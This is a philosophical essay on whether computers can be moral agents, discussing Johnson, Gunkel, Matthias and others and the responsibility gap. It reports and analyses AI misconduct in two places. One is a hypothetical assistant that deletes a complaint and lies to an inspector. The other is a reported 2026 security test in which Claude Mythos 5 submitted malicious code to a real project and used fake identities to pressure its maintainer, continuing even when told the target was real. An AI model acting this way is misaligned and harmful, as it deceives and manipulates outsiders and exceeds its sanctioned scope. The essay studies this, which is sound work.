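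If the copies have anything like beliefs and desires, they had the same ones when the instruction arrived, just as John and Jack did in Johnson's example. But it would be strange to say that B freely formed an intention to delete the complaint because a different random number came up. Software often uses a fixed procedure whose results only look random. The company could replace this with a device that measures quantum noise, but that would not make B any more of an agent. The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord made a similar point with a robot called PERI, which his laboratory programmed either to hold on to a globe, representing a good act, or to drop it, representing a bad one. As Sullins reports, Bringsjord argued that adding a random factor to the program might surprise the programmers but would not make PERI free.

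Johnson is therefore right that a non-deterministic computer need not be free. But her own example has the same problem. If John's temper or some other fact about him fully explains why he shot and Jack did not, then prior causes determined his decision after all. If nothing explains it, his decision looks a lot like B's draw. Johnson says that it came from his freedom, but this names the difference between John and Jack without explaining it. A libertarian might reply that John had reasons to shoot and reasons not to, so he would have acted for his own reasons either way. But in that reply, the act is John's because the reasons are his, and Powers thinks a computer could also have reasons of its own.

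Sullins goes further, calling free will a "red herring". He argues that culture, education and brain chemistry program people too, so if PERI is not a moral agent because it lacks free will, we may not be moral agents either. This overlooks that people can question their upbringing and sometimes reject it, while PERI cannot question its program. But a compatibilist could accept that difference and explain it by what people are able to do, without supposing that their choices are undetermined.

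B's actions after the draw may be more informative about whether it has intentions. Suppose it writes itself a plan to delete the complaint, remove the backup and tell the inspector that there were no complaints. It consults the plan at each step, and when it finds the backup locked, it looks for the password. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whom both Powers and Semler cite, connects intending with having a plan, and B behaves much like someone who has one. On Semler's argument, a system without consciousness could have intentions, but Semler does not claim that any existing AI system has them.

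Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and do not show true goal-directed behaviour in their environment. This describes a chess program better than it describes the two assistants, since nobody programmed B to search for that password. But B had no goal involving the complaint until the manager wrote to it and gave it one. Like Semler, Formosa and colleagues discuss AI in general, not language models in particular. Their conclusion is about the systems of 2025, so someone could accept it and still expect a later system to have agency and autonomy.

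### Does Johnson already concede too much?

Fritz and Brandt, writing in the German journal *Theologie und Philosophie*, criticise Johnson from the opposite side. They agree with her that computers are not moral agents, and they admire her later account of triadic agency, which holds only the humans responsible. But they object that she brings the behaviour of machines too far into the concept of agency. Because she says that artifacts have "intentionality", she must keep explaining that this differs from intending to act. She and Noorman also refuse to call artifacts agents in the sense that involves moral autonomy, but allow the word as a metaphor in the other two senses.

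Fritz and Brandt think that using the same words for people and machines makes them look like equal partners. This is harmless in a causal explanation, where all necessary conditions are equally necessary. But responsibility comes in degrees, and machines have none. They would describe what a machine does without calling the machine any kind of agent, and they suggest the word "factor", which Brey also chose.

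Johnson reportedly defends strong words such as "agency" on the grounds that they make people notice the part that technology plays. Her own 2006 argument about labels counts against this, since saying that computers have intentionality could also make people forget the designers. Powers starts from the idea he had shared with Johnson, that artifacts carry their designers' intentional states, and goes on to argue that computers could have intentional states of their own. He gives separate arguments for this, so the word did not mislead him. But using "intentionality" for both makes it easy to overlook the large difference between a shovel that fits the hand and a computer that wants something.

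## Is the view human-centred, and have learning machines overtaken it?

Johnson's third claim is that we must always judge a computer's behaviour together with the actions of its makers and users. The philosopher David Gunkel challenges this claim in *The Machine Question* (2012) and in a 2017 essay. He argues that Johnson's ethics is human-centred and that she relies on the instrumental theory of technology, the view that technologies are tools and that people are responsible for what those tools do. Gunkel thinks this theory works well for corkscrews and garden hoses but fails for machines that learn.

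### A human-centred ethics?

Gunkel can quote Johnson to support the charge that her view is human-centred. Her 1985 textbook describes computer ethics as "the study of human beings and society". In 2006 she wrote that computer systems, however independently they come to behave, will be "the products (direct or indirect) of human behavior". Gunkel thinks the whole field has shared this perspective since Walter Maner coined the term "computer ethics" in 1976.

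The charge of being human-centred could apply to two parts of Johnson's view, and it is much less fair to the first, her criterion for agency. The criterion requires mental states and an intending to act that comes from freedom, but it doesn't mention species. An alien could meet it, and a human in a coma would not. The being that an action harms or benefits need not be human either, so a man who kicks a dog has acted in the full moral sense. Johnson did take her criterion from the human case, but any theory of moral agency has to start from the agents everyone already recognises, and Floridi and Sanders also require their level of abstraction to include human beings.

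The second part is Johnson's claim that made things always stay tied to their makers. Suppose we lived beside the visitor for years, argued with her, forgave her and relied on her promises, and then learned that engineers on her planet had assembled her in a factory. By Johnson's criterion this should change nothing, provided the visitor has the right mental states and freedom. But if made things can never be considered apart from their makers, she would stop being an independent agent on the day we heard about the factory, which is hard to believe. The mistake is to let a being's origin decide whether it is an independent agent, whatever the being is like, and "human-centred" is not quite the right name for that mistake.

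Calling a view human-centred, even accurately, identifies where it comes from but doesn't show that it is false. Gunkel compares machines with animals, which philosophers also used to exclude from moral concern. But those philosophers were wrong because animals can suffer, which people could discover. To make a similar argument for machines, Gunkel would have to identify something they have that Johnson overlooks. He doesn't, and describes his 2017 essay as a diagnosis of the instrumental theory's problems.

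Gunkel does not look for inner properties because he and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh favour a relational approach. They hold that a being's moral standing depends on how people encounter and treat it rather than on inner properties that nobody can verify. Gunkel mentions American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who knew their units' robots were machines but still gave them names and battlefield promotions, risked their lives to protect them and mourned them when they were destroyed.

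The relational approach is mainly a theory of moral patients, those who deserve moral consideration. A soldier who grieves for a robot treats it as something that others can harm, but he would not expect a court martial to try it for disobeying orders. Someone could extend the approach to agents by saying that robots become responsible once people start to blame them. Thomas Hellström, who has written on military robots, comes close to this view. Johnson (2014) replies in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that his argument predicts how people will be inclined to treat robots but does not justify treating them that way.

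### Is Johnson an instrumentalist?

As Gunkel presents it, the instrumental theory is the view that tools are morally neutral, so we should evaluate only how people use them, and that people alone are responsible for the results.

Johnson rejects the first idea. She denied that landmines are neutral, and in the 2014 paper she disagrees with the business ethicist Richard De George on the same point. De George had attacked what he called the myth of amoral computing but conceded that moral language does not apply to computers themselves. Johnson thinks he was wrong to concede that. She accepts the second idea, and in the same paper she defends De George's claim that only people can be responsible.

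Gunkel's essay reflects this mixture, because he classifies her twice. He first quotes her as an instrumentalist. Later he quotes her triad of designer, artifact and user and places her among thinkers who distribute responsibility across networks of people and machines. The second label doesn't fit well either, because when she and Verdicchio applied the triad to the Volkswagen fraud, they held only the humans responsible. She is an instrumentalist about responsibility, but she doesn't think technology is neutral. Gunkel's second charge still applies to her, because learning machines cause trouble for the instrumentalist view of responsibility.

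### AlphaGo, Tay and the responsibility gap

Gunkel's two main cases date from March 2016. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned the board game Go from records of expert games and from playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Thore Graepel, one of its creators, said the team had no idea what moves it would come up with. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, soon posted racist messages. A company spokesperson first blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Microsoft then apologised for the messages, but Gunkel notes that it took responsibility only for failing to anticipate the abuse.

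He uses these cases to illustrate the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, two years before Johnson's paper. Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame people for what they cannot control. A learning machine can change its own rules while it operates, so at some point neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over what it does to be fairly blamed. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, found that none of them could fairly bear the responsibility, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

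Gunkel uses AlphaGo and Tay as examples, but he says it would be "going too far" to conclude that either is a moral agent. He understands responsibility as the ability to respond. AlphaGo could not answer questions about its moves, so its programmers and other observers had to explain them.

AlphaGo was unpredictable but harmed nobody. Tay caused offence, but it is a doubtful example of a responsibility gap. Although nobody at Microsoft could have predicted the particular messages, it was much easier to foresee that some people on Twitter would try to corrupt a program that learned from strangers. We similarly blame the owner of an aggressive dog for leaving the gate open, even if he couldn't have predicted which visitor it would bite.

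### Johnson's two replies

In 2006, Johnson imagined a similar case, in which a program learns, as it runs, how to infect other computers, although nobody wrote that behaviour into it. She answered that the program still learns as people programmed it to learn. This is true, but it establishes less than she needs. Choosing a learning procedure does not settle what a program will learn, because that also depends on its experience. Tay would presumably have stayed polite if its users had been polite. Johnson's answer identifies the people who took the risk, but it does not show that they controlled the outcome.

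Johnson has a better reply in the 2014 paper, where she separates two choices that people conflate when they talk of a responsibility gap. People may choose to release a system that nobody understands or controls, but they can do so without also choosing to accept an arrangement in which nobody answers for what it does.

The hospital with the triage program, for example, chose a system that keeps adjusting its own rules. Whether anyone must explain the April injuries to the patients, compensate them or change how the hospital works is a separate question. Regulators could settle it before the program is installed by ruling that the hospital answers for whatever the program does.

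Existing practice gives her some support. Strict liability law can make people pay for harm they could not have prevented, and several writers whom Johnson discusses use this to reject Matthias's principle about control. Others argue that answering for dangerous products is part of an engineer's job. Johnson also adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Such relationships come from shared expectations, so no technical fact about a machine can abolish them.

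But Matthias was worried about justice, and people can be made to pay or explain without having done wrong. Suppose the hospital tested its program thoroughly, checked the results every day and took every known precaution, and patients were harmed anyway. Strict liability would get them compensation, but it would be unfair to blame the staff. Nobody would be to blame for the harm, and Johnson's arrangements would not change that. This may be tolerable, since we already accept that nobody is to blame for some rare reactions to properly tested medicines, though we still want the manufacturer to investigate. Matthias is therefore right about some cases, but probably fewer than he thought, because people who release unpredictable machines have often skipped precautions they could have taken.

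Johnson concedes that a responsibility gap might occur and denies only that it is inevitable. She thinks Matthias and Sparrow overlook how much funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public influence what gets built. She cites a 2012 US Department of Defense report as evidence that development could go another way, because it put less emphasis on autonomous robots and more on robots that support human decisions. AI developers have since moved a long way towards autonomy. This makes her concession more important than it looked in 2014, though it does not refute her, since the developers could have chosen otherwise.

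The 2014 reply also creates a problem for Johnson's 2006 conclusion. She says future people might adopt an arrangement in which they expect robots to explain their own behaviour. If accountability depends on shared expectations, the idea of accountability doesn't itself rule out extending it to machines. Johnson prefers to keep humans responsible because this pressures developers to make their products safe, but that is again only a reason for a policy. She would have to return to her argument about freedom to show that computers can never be moral agents.

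### Does human responsibility exclude machine agency?

Ordinary cases suggest that people's responsibility for a machine does not make the machine any less of an agent. If a delivery driver runs someone over while reading his messages, his employer may have to answer for it, and may deserve blame for setting an impossible schedule, but the driver is no less a moral agent. So even if Johnson proved that a human always answers for what a computer does, she would not have proved that the computer is not an agent. As Gunkel recognises, a responsibility gap would not prove that it is one either.

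Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf reached a similar position in their 2008 paper on designing artificial agents. They asked whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. In their view, a program with a fixed table of rules is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for it. They held that the designer of a program that can rewrite its whole table would still have strong moral responsibility, even if the program learned and met Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Miller was also Johnson's co-author that year. His work with Grodzinsky and Wolf suggests that Johnson could give up her denial of machine agency and keep nearly everything she says about designers.

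### An application: the July 2026 security test

A recent incident resembles the program Johnson imagined in 2006. The philosophers' theories all predate the incident, so applying them to it is an inference.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran the exercise 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The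 maintainer refused, and UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

During the test, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation to see whether this explained the attack. They made up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its earlier work, each adding information that suggested the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, the model, when asked, usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

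Gunkel's reason for denying that AlphaGo was responsible no longer applies in its simple form, because anyone can ask Mythos 5 about its conduct and get a relevant moral answer. But those answers had little influence on what it did. It did poorly on Semler's test of responding to reasons, since evidence of harm to a real person did not change its behaviour, while a direct prohibition changed it a lot. This looks more like imperfect obedience than concern for the maintainer. The inconsistency between its answers and its conduct does not settle the matter, since people who say that lying is wrong also lie. Wallach and Allen could say that the model showed some functional morality when answering questions and much less during a long task.

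Floridi and Sanders would probably count Mythos 5 as a moral agent, at least at a level of abstraction where observers see it change its approach after failed attempts. Whether it was an evil one depends on the threshold function. The model was evil if the function counts attacks on outsiders and the tolerance is zero, but good if the function counts people harmed, since a maintainer was paying attention and no one was harmed.

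Johnson would insist on examining Anthropic and UK AISI along with the model, and the two organisations partly did this. UK AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had allowed internet access without live monitoring, had not told the model to avoid manipulating people, and had been slow to reconsider these risks as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though it misbehaved in some runs without that fault. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have given it. Johnson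 would want to know whether Anthropic's phrase refers to a fault in the model or to a failure by the company that trained it.

Johnson also feared that talk of machine agents would distract people from the humans involved. UK AISI described an agent that pursued its goal and tried to deceive people, but in the same report UK AISI also listed its own mistakes and promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. The vocabulary did not prevent scrutiny in this case. But this is only one case, and UK AISI chose to publish what went wrong. A company defending itself in court might find it more convenient to blame the model.

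The incident is also harder for Johnson because her account of how designers' and users' intentions enter into what a machine does explains less here than it did for the car or the landmine. Volkswagen's software deceived the testers because people at the company wanted it to, and even the soldiers who laid the landmine meant it to kill somebody. AISI wanted Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, but UK AISI says that nobody instructed it to deceive. Human intentions therefore explain why the model was looking for the data, but not why it lied to a stranger to get it. Johnson can still say that both organisations took a risk with a system they did not fully understand, and they could be responsible on that ground.
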